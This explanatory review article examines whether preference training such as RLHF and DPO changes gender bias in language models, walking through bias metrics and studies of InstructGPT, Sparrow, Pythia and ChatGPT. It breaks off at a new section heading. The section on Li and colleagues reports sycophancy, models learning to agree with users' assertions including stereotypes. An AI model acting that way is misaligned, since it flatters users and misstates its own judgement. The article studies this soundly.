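# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback reduce gender bias in language models, and does the effect reverse with model size?

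## How models are trained on human preferences and how their gender bias is measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. Developers build one by fitting billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to a very large collection of writing. The model learns the patterns in that writing, including stereotypes about women and men. For example, it tends to continue a sentence about a nurse with "she" and one about a carpenter with "he". Most developers then train the model further on human judgements of its answers to make it more useful and less harmful. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

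Researchers don't yet know whether this further training reduces gender bias. Large models often respond to training differently from small ones, so the same training might lower a bias score in a model with one billion parameters (1B) and raise it in one with a hundred billion (100B). Testing this requires attention to what the training rewards and what the score counts, because two reasonable scores can move in opposite directions on the same model.

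### From base model to preference training

A base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, continues a sentence the way similar sentences in its training text continued. Given "The nurse checked the chart because", it might assign a probability of 0.60 to "she", 0.30 to "he" and 0.10 to "they". (These figures are invented, and a real model would leave some probability for other words.) The model learns these probabilities from its training text, so they reflect how often nurses in that text were women and how writers referred to them.

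Post-training is everything developers do to the model after this point. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the sequence that much later work has followed. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3B, 6B and 175B) and hired about 40 contractors. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The contractors wrote answers to prompts, about 13,000 in the full dataset, and training raised the probability of those answers. A contractor who finished the nurse sentence with "they wanted to confirm the dose" would make the model slightly more likely to write "they", but if most contractors wrote "she", the model would shift toward "she".

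Preference training asks less of people, who only have to compare answers that the model has already produced. A contractor might see the nurse sentence finished once with "she wanted to confirm the dose" and once with "they wanted to confirm the dose", and pick one. In RLHF, developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how well people would like the answer. For one pair, the reward model's loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

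$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor picked, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so that $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ estimates the probability that a person would pick $y_w$. When the two answers have equal scores, the estimate is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the picked answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and averaged the loss over the pairs.

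The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ for the model as it stood after SFT, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the expected reward. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the answers the model now gives, of the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability has changed. It is zero for an unchanged model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving. Without this penalty, a model can drift into odd text that scores well only because of errors in the reward model. In their main models, Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary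 text well.

The objective has a known solution in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose that SFT left the probabilities in the nurse example unchanged, and that the reward model scores "they" highly and gives "she" and "he" the same score. Training then multiplies the probabilities of "she" and "he" by the same factor. If the probability of "they" rises to 0.80, the remaining 0.20 still splits two to one, with roughly 0.13 for "she" and 0.07 for "he". At the optimum, the ratio of "she" to "he" grows only if the reward model scores "she" above "he". Real training stops short of the optimum, so the ratio can drift for other reasons, and falling entropy (less varied answers) may be one of them. But the formula shows that a model can use gendered words less often without changing which gender it favors.

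Neither formula contains a term for gender, so any effect RLHF has on pronouns comes through the people who compare the answers. That signal is weak, partly because a mild preference for "they" over "she" is combined with much stronger preferences about accuracy, tone and length. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to watch for biased and toxic language, but during training they ranked helpfulness to the user above avoiding harm. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one contractor.

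Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. As Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) explain in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, DPO compares how much the probability of each answer has changed since the start of training, and widens the difference in favor of the chosen answer. If "they" is the chosen continuation and "she" the rejected one, training can do this by raising the probability of "they", lowering that of "she", or both. The pair does not directly constrain the probability of "he", which can end up higher or lower. Paraschou and colleagues avoided this kind of imbalance in their own data. One of their questions asks which of two preschool teachers, a man and a woman, is good at the job, without giving evidence about either. They made two training pairs from it, both with "Not answerable" as the chosen answer, one rejecting the woman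 and the other rejecting the man.

Newer pipelines often apply several of these methods in sequence. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examines four successive versions of a model: base, SFT, DPO and RLVR. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer instead of from people's preferences. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot therefore mixes the effects of several stages, and researchers can attribute a change to preference training only if they also test the intermediate versions.

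### Three things that go by the name of gender bias

A model that writes "she" for the nurse has linked an occupation with a gender. *ProText* (2026), which introduces a dataset of longer texts, uses "gendering" to mean any case where a system assumes a person's gender although nothing in the context indicates it. It is not always obvious whether such a link is a fault. In the US labour data used in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018), 90% of nurses are women, so a model that gives "she" a probability of 0.60 understates the share of women among nurses. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) leave open whether a model's pronouns should match employment figures or be unrelated to them, and suggest that the answer may depend on the setting.

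Drawing a wrong inference from a stereotype is harder to defend. In the sentence "The physician thanked the nurse because he had stayed late to help", "he" refers to the nurse, so a model that takes "he" to be the physician has misread the sentence. Statistics about groups also don't justify relying on a stereotype when the text leaves the answer open. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *BBQ* that a few of the stereotypes they test match real average differences between groups, but they note that this doesn't justify attributing the trait to a particular person in a story.

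Then there is unequal treatment, where a model decides differently about a woman and a man who are otherwise alike. Two identical applications for a nursing post, one from Mary and one from Mark, should get the same answer, and the natural measure is the difference

$$D = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{woman}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{man})$$

Ganguli and colleagues test this kind of discrimination separately from stereotyping, but their test concerns admission to a law school course and varies the student's race.

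A model can have one of these problems without the others. Zhao and colleagues tested a neural system that scored more than 20 points lower on hard sentences when the pronoun went against the stereotype than when it matched. When they swapped all the male and female references in ordinary text, the system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. The system had the association, but it relied on other clues where ordinary text offered them. Most studies of preference training and gender measure occupational associations because they are easy to measure. Their results apply to hiring or lending decisions only by analogy.

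### The main measures

*ProText* sorts existing tests into sentence templates, open completions and multiple choice. The most widely used template tests date from April 2018 and were written for coreference systems, programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) presented one of these tests, Winogender, which has 120 templates covering 60 occupations. Each template mentions a worker, another person and a pronoun. Filling in "she", "he" or "they" and varying the other person gives 720 sentences, written so that the right reading does not depend on which pronoun is used. A majority of human readers chose the intended reading for all but two sentences. For the three coreference systems tested, switching between the male and the female pronoun changed the answer in 68%, 28% and 13% of the sentence pairs. The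 systems' lean toward women or men in each occupation also correlated with US labour statistics, at 0.55, 0.31 and 0.31.

Later researchers turned Winogender into a test of pronoun probabilities. Ganguli and colleagues kept the 180 sentences in which the pronoun refers to the worker, one of them about a nurse whose shift is about to end, and left the pronoun blank. They then recorded how probable the model made "her", "his" and "their". The score is the Pearson correlation across occupations between $p_o$, the model's probability of a female pronoun for occupation $o$, and $b_o$, the share of women in that occupation according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics:

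$$\rho = \frac{\sum_o (p_o - \bar p)(b_o - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_o (p_o - \bar p)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_o (b_o - \bar b)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model's probability of using a female pronoun rises exactly linearly with women's share of the jobs, and 0 means no linear relation. The correlation $\rho$ would not change if, in every occupation, training cut the probability of "she" to three tenths of its old value or added the same amount to it. The base model in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* gave a higher female share than the labour statistics for nearly all of 84 occupations, which the correlation alone would not show.

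Winogender has other weaknesses. *WinoPron* (2024) criticises the original analysis for treating different grammatical forms of a pronoun as equivalent and for looking only at "he" and "she". Rudinger and colleagues themselves warned that their sentences can show bias in a system but not prove its absence.

WinoBias, the set by Zhao and colleagues, measures wrong inferences more directly. It has 3,160 sentences built on 40 occupations, and in each the grammar or the sense of the sentence settles who the pronoun refers to. In the pro-stereotypical half the pronoun belongs to an occupation that its gender dominates, such as "she" for a nurse. In the anti-stereotypical half it does not. The score is the difference in accuracy:

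$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{pro}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{anti}}$$

The original study tested the neural system on sentences that require world knowledge and reported F1, a common variant of accuracy. The system scored 76.0 when the stereotype pointed to the right answer and 49.4 when it pointed to the wrong one. The gap averaged 21.1 points across three systems and both sentence types.

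A third approach compares the two genders by their ratio. For $N$ occupations, the mean absolute log-ratio score is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left|\log \frac{P(\text{female word} \mid o)}{P(\text{male word} \mid o)}\right|$$

The bias measure is zero when every occupation is evenly split between genders. Taking the absolute value stops a lean toward women in nursing from cancelling a lean toward men in carpentry. Results depend on which gendered words the researcher counts. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher model, looked at gendered words after an occupation and found substantially less bias when it counted only "male" and "female" than when it summed over its full list of 28 terms.

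Preference training makes such ratios harder to measure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, found that its RLHF models were more than ten times less likely than ordinary language models to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. With probabilities this small, the ratio between female and male words would be mostly noise. The researchers therefore reversed the sentence and measured the probability of the occupation given the gendered word, which avoids relying on completions the models rarely produce. By Bayes' rule, the log ratios in the two directions differ by a constant, the model's overall lean toward women or men. To the extent that a model's probabilities are consistent across differently worded sentences, the reversed score will therefore miss a general shift toward women.

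The most common multiple-choice test is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, by Parrish and colleagues. It contains 58,492 questions on nine kinds of social bias, gender among them. In one, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. In the ambiguous version nothing more follows, and the right answer is some form of "unknown". In the disambiguated version a further sentence supplies the answer. Each question also has a counterpart (who is good at maths?), so that a model which simply picks the girl every time does not count as holding a stereotype about maths. For the ambiguous questions the bias score is

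$$s_{\text{AMB}} = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}} - 1\right)$$

where $n_{\text{biased}}$ counts the answers that fit the stereotype and $n_{\text{not unknown}}$ counts all answers that name a person. For disambiguated questions the score is the bracket on its own. Imagine a model that answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions and follows the stereotype in 15 of the other 20. The bracket comes to 0.5 and the score to 0.10. After further training, the model answers "unknown" 95 times and follows the stereotype in all five remaining cases. The bracket has doubled to 1, while the score has halved to 0.05. Parrish and colleagues chose this scaling deliberately, on the reasonable ground that a biased answer does more harm the more often it occurs. They also cautioned that a score near zero, resting on a few dozen templates per category,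 does not show a model to be unbiased. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* ran into a version of this problem with a simplified BBQ and a different metric: even models with no corrective training looked unbiased, and the researchers blamed the measurement.

The plainest measure is the rate of agreement with stereotyped statements. A researcher puts $n$ statements to the model, such as "Women make better nurses than men", and computes

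$$A = \frac{n_{\text{agree}}}{n}$$

The agreement rate depends on how the researcher counts refusals. A model that agrees with most things will look prejudiced unless the list of statements includes their opposites. Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, use the term explicit bias for stereotypes that a model states, and implicit bias for those it assumes while writing about something else. An agreement rate is a direct test and captures only explicit bias, while the pronoun in the nurse sentence is an indirect test.

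Ouyang and colleagues used one more score, based on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers. They took pairs of sentences that differ in the group mentioned and computed the relative probability $q$ of one sentence in the pair. The entropy of that two-way choice is

$$H = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both sentences are equally probable, and a lower value is interpreted as more bias. The formula doesn't account for which sentence is stereotyped, so a model that strongly favours the male nurse gets the same score as one that equally strongly favours the female nurse.

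### The nurse before and after training

In the earlier example of the nurse who checked the chart, the model gave "she" a probability of 0.60, "he" 0.30 and "they" 0.10 before preference training. Afterwards, it might give "she" 0.18, "he" 0.02 and "they" 0.80.

| Measure | Before | After | Bias by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between "she" and "he" | 0.30 | 0.16 | Falls |
| Log ratio of "she" to "he" | 0.69 | 2.20 | Rises |
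| Gap after rescaling "she" and "he" to sum to 1 | 0.33 | 0.80 | Rises |
| Entropy of the choice between "she" and "he", in bits | 0.92 | 0.47 | Rises |

The raw gap counts "they" as an answer. OccuGender, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, similarly reports male, female and "diverse" shares of the total, with "they" included in "diverse". The other three measures exclude "they" and cover only the model's gendered answers.

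Both verdicts reflect real changes in what the model writes. In a hundred sentences, it used to produce 60 female nurses and 30 male ones, and it now produces 18 and 2, so it assumes a gender far less often. But among the nurses who are given a gender, the share of men has fallen from one in three to one in ten. This is an improvement for someone who objects to unwarranted assumptions about gender, but a step backwards for someone who worries that male nurses are disappearing from the text. The log ratio is also more sensitive than the raw gap to small errors in the estimates. If the estimated probability of "he" fell from 0.02 to 0.01, the log ratio would jump from 2.20 to 2.89, while the raw gap would change by only 0.01.

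The choice between the log ratio and the raw gap also affects comparisons across model sizes. If large models used "they" more after training and small ones did not, a study using the log ratio could report that the effect of training reverses with size, while a study using the raw gap found steady improvement for the same models. To support a claim that preference training makes large models more biased, a study therefore needs to report the probabilities of all three pronouns as well as the summary score.

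### Whether short tests predict bias in longer writing

All of these measures rely on a word or a choice among fixed options, but people mostly ask models for longer text. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer requests that Ouyang and colleagues examined, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%. The measures are useful to the extent that they predict bias in longer text.

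Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked this for gender and occupation. They call tests grounded in actual use RUTEd evaluations, for Realistic Use and Tangible Effects. Their short test gives the model an occupation followed by "is" and records the probabilities of male and female next words, rescaled to sum to one. Their long tasks ask for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be, say, a nurse, for a sketch of a nurse who uses an AI product, and for a simple paragraph about a nurse for people learning English. The occupations were the 40 from WinoBias. Most models wrote 30 texts per occupation and task, and the researchers classed each text as male or female by its pronouns. They then computed three scores for every test, with $p^m_o$ and $p^f_o$ for the male and female shares and $p^s_o$ and $p^a_o$ for the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical ones:

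$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_o |p^m_o - p^f_o| \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_o (p^m_o - p^f_o) \qquad \text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_o (p^s_o - p^a_o)$$

Despite its name, a higher neutrality score means more bias. It is the rescaled gap of the nurse example, averaged over occupations.

Results on the short test predicted results on the long ones poorly. The rank correlations between them, one for each pairing of score and task, ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12. The long tasks barely predicted one another either, with average correlations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. Even within one model family, the ranking of sizes depended on the task. The 13B version of Meta's Llama-2 was the least biased of its three sizes by the neutrality score on the short test, but in only three of the nine long-form results, as expected by chance.

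The study covered nine models, but word probabilities were unavailable for two of them, so each correlation between short and long tests is based on seven models from two families. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The study therefore cannot rule out a moderate link in any single case, though the number of negative correlations makes a strong, general link unlikely. It also leaves out texts without gendered pronouns, such as those that refer to a nurse only as "they". Finally, it compares finished models with each other, whereas the comparison that matters for RLHF is between the same model before and after training. A test that ranks models poorly might still detect that change.

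*Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* (2025) comes closer to addressing that last point. The study fine-tuned speech language models to give either stereotyped or unbiased answers to multiple-choice questions about gender, then examined their long answers. It found no clear sign that the trained behaviour carried over, and biases visible in the multiple-choice format often disappeared or even reversed. Because the models took spoken input, the result may not fully transfer to text. Still, it suggests that preference training could teach a model to pass a multiple-choice bias test without changing the stories it writes.

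Studies of text models have found similar results. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) adapted the BBQ approach to a writing task and compared bias scores in the two formats across models. The scores had no detectable relation in English (coefficient 0.015, p = 0.83) and a slightly negative one in Korean. *BiAxisBias* (2026) found that 9 of 28 pairs of models switched order when the task changed. That is a lot of disagreement, but random orderings would switch about half the pairs, so a model's rank on one task carries some information about its rank on another. Wording also affected the results, which were unstable in 10.5% of cases across three phrasings of a prompt, compared with 6.3% when researchers repeated the identical prompt. Both studies cover social bias in general, and gender bias may behave somewhat differently.

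*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports a strong correlation between the bias measured on synthetic texts and on real ones. It keeps a task fixed and swaps the people or organisations mentioned in it. Its subject is again wider than gender. The result is easier to reconcile with the others because its synthetic and real texts pose the same task, whereas Lum and colleagues changed the task from finishing a phrase to telling a story. Invented sentences may do little harm to a bias test if the model performs the same task on them as it will in use. If so, a pronoun score that falls after RLHF is good evidence about pronouns in short sentences but rather weak evidence about bedtime stories or letters of recommendation.

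## What general preference training does to gender bias

Developers rarely collect preference data with gender in mind. Annotators choose the more helpful or less harmful answer on any subject users bring up, and few of their comparisons concern women and men. General preference data therefore differs greatly from data written to reduce gender bias, such as the preschool-teacher pairs of Paraschou and colleagues. Researchers who tested models before and after general preference training saw bias scores stay flat in some cases, rise in others and fall in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests.

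### The first tests, in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT, their name for the RLHF-trained versions of GPT-3, on modified versions of Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two sets of sentence pairs. CrowS-Pairs covers race and religion as well as gender. By the entropy measure, InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3. When the researchers added an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT's entropy fell, which indicates more bias by this measure.

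The same instruction to be respectful had the opposite effect on toxic language. With it, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without it the advantage disappeared. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3. Preference training had apparently made the model better at following instructions about tone, whether they called for respectful or toxic text. A model can follow an instruction to be respectful by avoiding insults, but the instruction gives little guidance on which of two polite sentences should be more probable.

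The entropy result is hard to interpret because the measure ignores the direction of a preference. A model that puts 90% of its probability on the stereotyped sentence in half of the pairs, and 90% on the other sentence in the rest, has an average entropy of 0.47 bits. A model that puts 70% on the stereotyped sentence in every pair has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The first model counts as more biased because its entropy is lower, although it has no overall lean toward stereotypes and the second favors them in every pair. Ouyang and colleagues recognized this problem. They found no clear pattern in the bias, and thought that the instructed models had become more certain of their outputs, stereotyped or not. Their tests therefore give no sign that RLHF reduced bias, and only weak evidence that RLHF increased it.

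### Harm that no single answer reveals

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind also measured the direction of bias in Sparrow, a chatbot they built from the 70B model Chinchilla. They wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, one of which forbids stereotypes and other harmful generalizations about groups of people. Human raters picked the best of several replies, as in ordinary RLHF. In a separate task, raters received a single rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. The researchers trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgment and used both in reinforcement learning. Raters who tried to make the finished model break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

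A chatbot can follow the rule about stereotypes in every conversation and still be biased. Glaese and colleagues distinguish instance harms, which a reader can identify from one example, from distributional harms, which depend on how the model behaves in aggregate. A statement that women don't make good scientists is an instance harm, while rarely mentioning women when users ask about notable scientists is a distributional harm, even though every answer may be accurate and polite.

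The distinction matters for RLHF because raters judge answers one conversation at a time. Suppose a hundred users each ask for the name of a notable scientist, and the model names a man in 95 of its answers. A rater who sees one of these answers has no reason to mark it down. The reward model learns from such judgments and also scores one answer at a time, so the training signal doesn't reflect that only five answers named a woman. Training could make the imbalance worse without anyone noticing, for instance if raters slightly prefer the most famous names. Glaese and colleagues point to earlier work outside dialogue in which efforts to reduce instance harms such as toxicity had made distributional harms worse.

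They tested for this on Winogender, WinoBias and BBQ by comparing Sparrow after reinforcement learning with the same Chinchilla model given only a prompt that demonstrated good behavior. Their basic bias score is the bracketed part of the BBQ formula, $2f - 1$, where $f$ is the share of stereotyped answers among all answers that either fit or went against the stereotype.

On Winogender the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10, which means the share of stereotyped answers, $f$, rose from 53% to 55%. This change is small, and chance could move a share like this by a point or two even if the researchers used all 720 Winogender sentences, although testing both models on the same sentences makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference on the harder WinoBias sentences, where grammar gives no clue to whom the pronoun refers, even though the training included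 a rule against stereotypes. Both versions were about 36 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer matched the stereotype, which is a very large gap.

Bias increased most clearly on the ambiguous questions in BBQ. The average bias score across all the social groups in the test doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, and scores rose in 10 of 11 categories. Glaese and colleagues reported larger effects for physical appearance, disability and age, so the average may overstate the change for gender.

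They attribute much of the increase to the trained model abstaining less often. The score for ambiguous questions depends on abstention as well as on the model's lean toward the stereotype. Some invented figures show how much abstention alone can do. Suppose that three quarters of the model's guesses fit the stereotype, both before and after training, which makes the lean 0.5:

| | Abstains | Guesses that fit the stereotype, per 100 questions | Score |
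|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 7.5 | 0.05 |
| After training | 80% | 15 | 0.10 |

The model's tendency to associate groups with stereotypes is the same in both rows, but it acts on that tendency twice as often, which is worse for the people it describes. The preference data is a plausible cause, because raters who want a helpful chatbot will often choose a definite answer over "I don't know". Sparrow's rules on helpfulness, for example, included answering the user's questions. If developers reward caution instead, the model will act on the same tendency less often.

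For Winogender and WinoBias, Glaese and colleagues compared the probabilities of two fixed options. A common weakness of this method is that a chatbot might be unlikely to produce either option. For BBQ, they had Sparrow write its answers, so the score reflects what it would say when given the question in that format.

### Agreement with stereotyped statements

The largest reported increase in gender bias comes from *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025), which trained four models on general preference data and measured their bias before training, after SFT and after preference training. The models were Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B, and Llama-7B. The data was about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's public collection of conversations, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two replies.

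The researchers first trained each model to imitate the chosen replies. They then trained one version of that model with DPO and another with RLHF using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues had also used. The reward model for PPO picked the reply that people preferred in 69% of held-out pairs.

Li and colleagues measured bias with 1,152 stereotyped statements from an earlier benchmark. The statements apply 16 stereotypes to 24 demographic groups, each in three wordings. The researchers asked the model whether it agreed with each statement and sorted the replies into "yes", "no" and "neutral or uncertain". The bias score, which is the agreement rate, rose from under 0.4 before training to over 0.8 after either PPO or DPO. Averaged over the models and the two methods, the increase was 150%. Scores also rose when the researchers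 added a system prompt designed to provoke bad behavior.

SFT caused most of this increase, and it is not preference training in the strict sense because it involves no comparisons. Later training with PPO and DPO did not bring agreement back down.

The toxicity results from the same experiment suggest why imitating preferred replies and learning from comparisons can have different effects. An automatic classifier rated 5.7% of the chosen replies as highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. A model that imitates the chosen replies therefore still learns from some toxic text, while one trained on the comparison learns that the less toxic reply is usually better. Toxicity did rise slightly after SFT and fall slightly after PPO or DPO, with a negligible net effect. The stereotype scores didn't recover this way, perhaps because the preferred replies in this data weren't reliably the ones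 that rejected stereotypes.

In one training example, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb or whether that is a myth. One of the two replies begins by conceding that some stereotypes are well-founded, and the other says that it depends a little on the situation. Neither plainly rejects the stereotype, so a model that imitates whichever reply a person picks learns to treat the stereotype as an open question.

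Li and colleagues also tried to trace the change back to the training data with influence functions, a method for estimating how a model's errors on a test would change if one training example had counted for more. Writing $I'(z_i)$ for the estimated influence of training example $z_i$, they averaged over all $n$ examples:

$$\bar I = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{I'(z_i)}{\max_j |I'(z_j)|}$$

A higher value means that more of the examples pushed the model in the direction it moved. For stereotypes, Pythia-6.9B had a value of 0.064 for SFT, 0.039 for PPO and 0.045 for DPO. The values for Llama-7B were 0.115, 0.044 and 0.027. These figures fit the finding that SFT did most of the damage. They are a rough guide, though, because the formula scales each step by its most influential example, so one extreme example can shrink the average for a whole step.

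#### Prejudice or agreeableness

Li and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to agree with users, a tendency called sycophancy. People who rate conversations for helpfulness tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their choices may learn to agree with whatever a user asserts, including stereotypes. Li and colleagues did not test this hypothesis separately.

Their test cannot distinguish prejudice from a tendency to agree with whatever the model is told, because the list leaves out the opposite statements. A model that agreed with 85% of the statements and 83% of their opposites would get the same score as one that agreed with 85% of the statements and 10% of their opposites, even though the first would have hardly any views about social groups and the second would be prejudiced.

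Another result in the same paper offers some indirect evidence. Li and colleagues gave the models 983 short descriptions of immoral acts and asked whether each act was against human morality. The right answer was always "yes". The models answered "no" 56.8% of the time before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. The researchers report this as an improvement in ethics, but a greater tendency to answer "yes" would both lower this rate and raise measured bias on the other test, so it may partly explain both changes.

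A general habit of answering "yes" probably doesn't fully explain the models' agreement with stereotypes. After training, they agreed with more than eight in ten stereotypes but still answered "no" to nearly four in ten of the immoral acts. Sycophancy could explain this gap, since it would show most on the stereotype test, which presents a claim and prompts the model to endorse it. Real acceptance of the stereotypes could also explain it. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions also fell by an average of 25%, again mostly because of SFT. A habit of answering "yes" cannot explain errors in a choice among four or five options, so SFT may have made the models worse at judging claims in general.

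The score also depends little on gender stereotypes. Its 1,152 statements cover 24 groups, so each group accounts for 48 statements, or about 4% of the total. If a model went from rejecting every stereotype about women to accepting every one, the overall score would move by only about four points. An increase of more than 40 points must reflect changes across many groups and is compatible with almost any result for women. The increase is therefore good evidence that general preference data can fail to teach a small model to reject stereotypes, but weak evidence about gender bias.

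### How ChatGPT treats users with different names

The main evidence of improvement comes from answers to ordinary requests. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) summarizes a study of whether the chatbot treats users differently based on their names. The study concerns what OpenAI's researchers call first-person fairness, meaning how bias affects the person using the chatbot, whereas most fairness research concerns decisions about third parties, such as which applicant an employer should interview. ChatGPT often has the user's name, either because the user mentioned it while drafting an email or because the system saved it from an earlier conversation.

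The basic experiment changes only the user's name. For a set of public conversations, the researchers generated one reply for a user with a name such as John and another for a user with a name such as Amanda. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether the difference between the replies reflected a harmful stereotype, without indicating which name belonged to which reply. Human raters judged the same conversations, and for gender their ratings matched GPT-4o's more than 90% of the time. Using GPT-4o allowed the researchers to study patterns across millions of real requests without reading private conversations. The full study covered six language models and 66 tasks in nine domains.

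Harmful stereotypes appeared in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for some domains on older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model named in OpenAI's comparison, had the highest rate. Answer quality, including accuracy, didn't depend on the gender that a name suggested.

The researchers also found that reinforcement learning during post-training significantly reduced these biases. This is the most direct evidence that the later stages of training can reduce gender bias in realistic use. It does not isolate the effect of human preferences, since reinforcement learning in a commercial model can also use other sources of reward, such as written rules or automatic checks.

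The result is a little surprising given the Sparrow results. A rater who compares two replies to John never sees what Amanda would have received, so no single comparison can reveal a difference in how they are treated, as with the missing women scientists. One possible explanation is that training on quality pulls the replies to John and Amanda toward the same good answer, which would reduce the difference even if raters never noticed it. If the best advice on a cover letter doesn't depend on the applicant's gender, a model that gets better at giving that advice will also treat John and Amanda more alike.

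That explanation would work less well for creative tasks, where the problems were concentrated, because those tasks have no single best answer. Harmful stereotypes were more likely in open-ended tasks with longer replies, and "Write a story" had the highest rate of any prompt tested. Users with female-sounding names also got female protagonists more often, which OpenAI notes some users might welcome.

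A model could score perfectly on this test and still show other kinds of gender bias. If John and Amanda each ask for a story about a nurse and both get a female nurse, the replies don't differ, so the stereotype doesn't affect the score. A fall in name-based bias is therefore consistent with the unchanged WinoBias gap in Sparrow, because WinoBias measures what a model assumes about people in a text, not how it treats its user. The study also used names with binary gender associations, mostly in English, so it does not cover how the chatbot treats nonbinary users.

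### Bias tests in current system cards

Developers still include both kinds of test in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI made the names method part of its standard evaluations after the 2024 study and included a first-person fairness evaluation in the system card for GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, includes BBQ. The model's results were mixed compared with Claude Mythos 5's across Anthropic's standard safety evaluations, which also cover harmful requests and user wellbeing. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 performed similarly to previous Claude models on bias and integrity.

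These comparisons measure changes from one release to the next, not the effect of preference training, because Anthropic generally tests the final version of a model. If two successive models both score 0.02 on BBQ, preference training might have lowered each score from 0.10 or left it unchanged. A developer could find out which with little extra work by running the same test on the versions it saved before preference training.

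### Which tests tend to improve

Preference training is most likely to improve bias scores when better answers to ordinary requests also happen to be less biased. The best example is the reduction in name-based differences in ChatGPT's replies. Toxicity, which raters can recognize in a single reply, also fell in InstructGPT, but only when the model was told to be respectful.

Preference training has shown little benefit on tests of association. InstructGPT's preferences between paired sentences stayed about as lopsided as GPT-3's, and Sparrow's WinoBias gap remained large. Raters seldom see a choice that depends on whom a pronoun refers to. These tests can also miss real improvements, such as the drop in gendered words in Anthropic's 2022 RLHF models.

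Results on ambiguous questions and stereotyped statements depend heavily on a model's general answering habits. Training that rewards definite answers will tend to raise the BBQ score, as it seems to have done for Sparrow, while training that rewards caution will tend to lower it. Agreement with stereotypes can rise because a model has become more likely to agree with statements in general. Researchers should report how often the model abstains on the ambiguous questions and how often it agrees with the opposite of each stereotyped statement, because without those figures a change in score could reflect only a change in answering habits.

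## When preference training shifts models toward women

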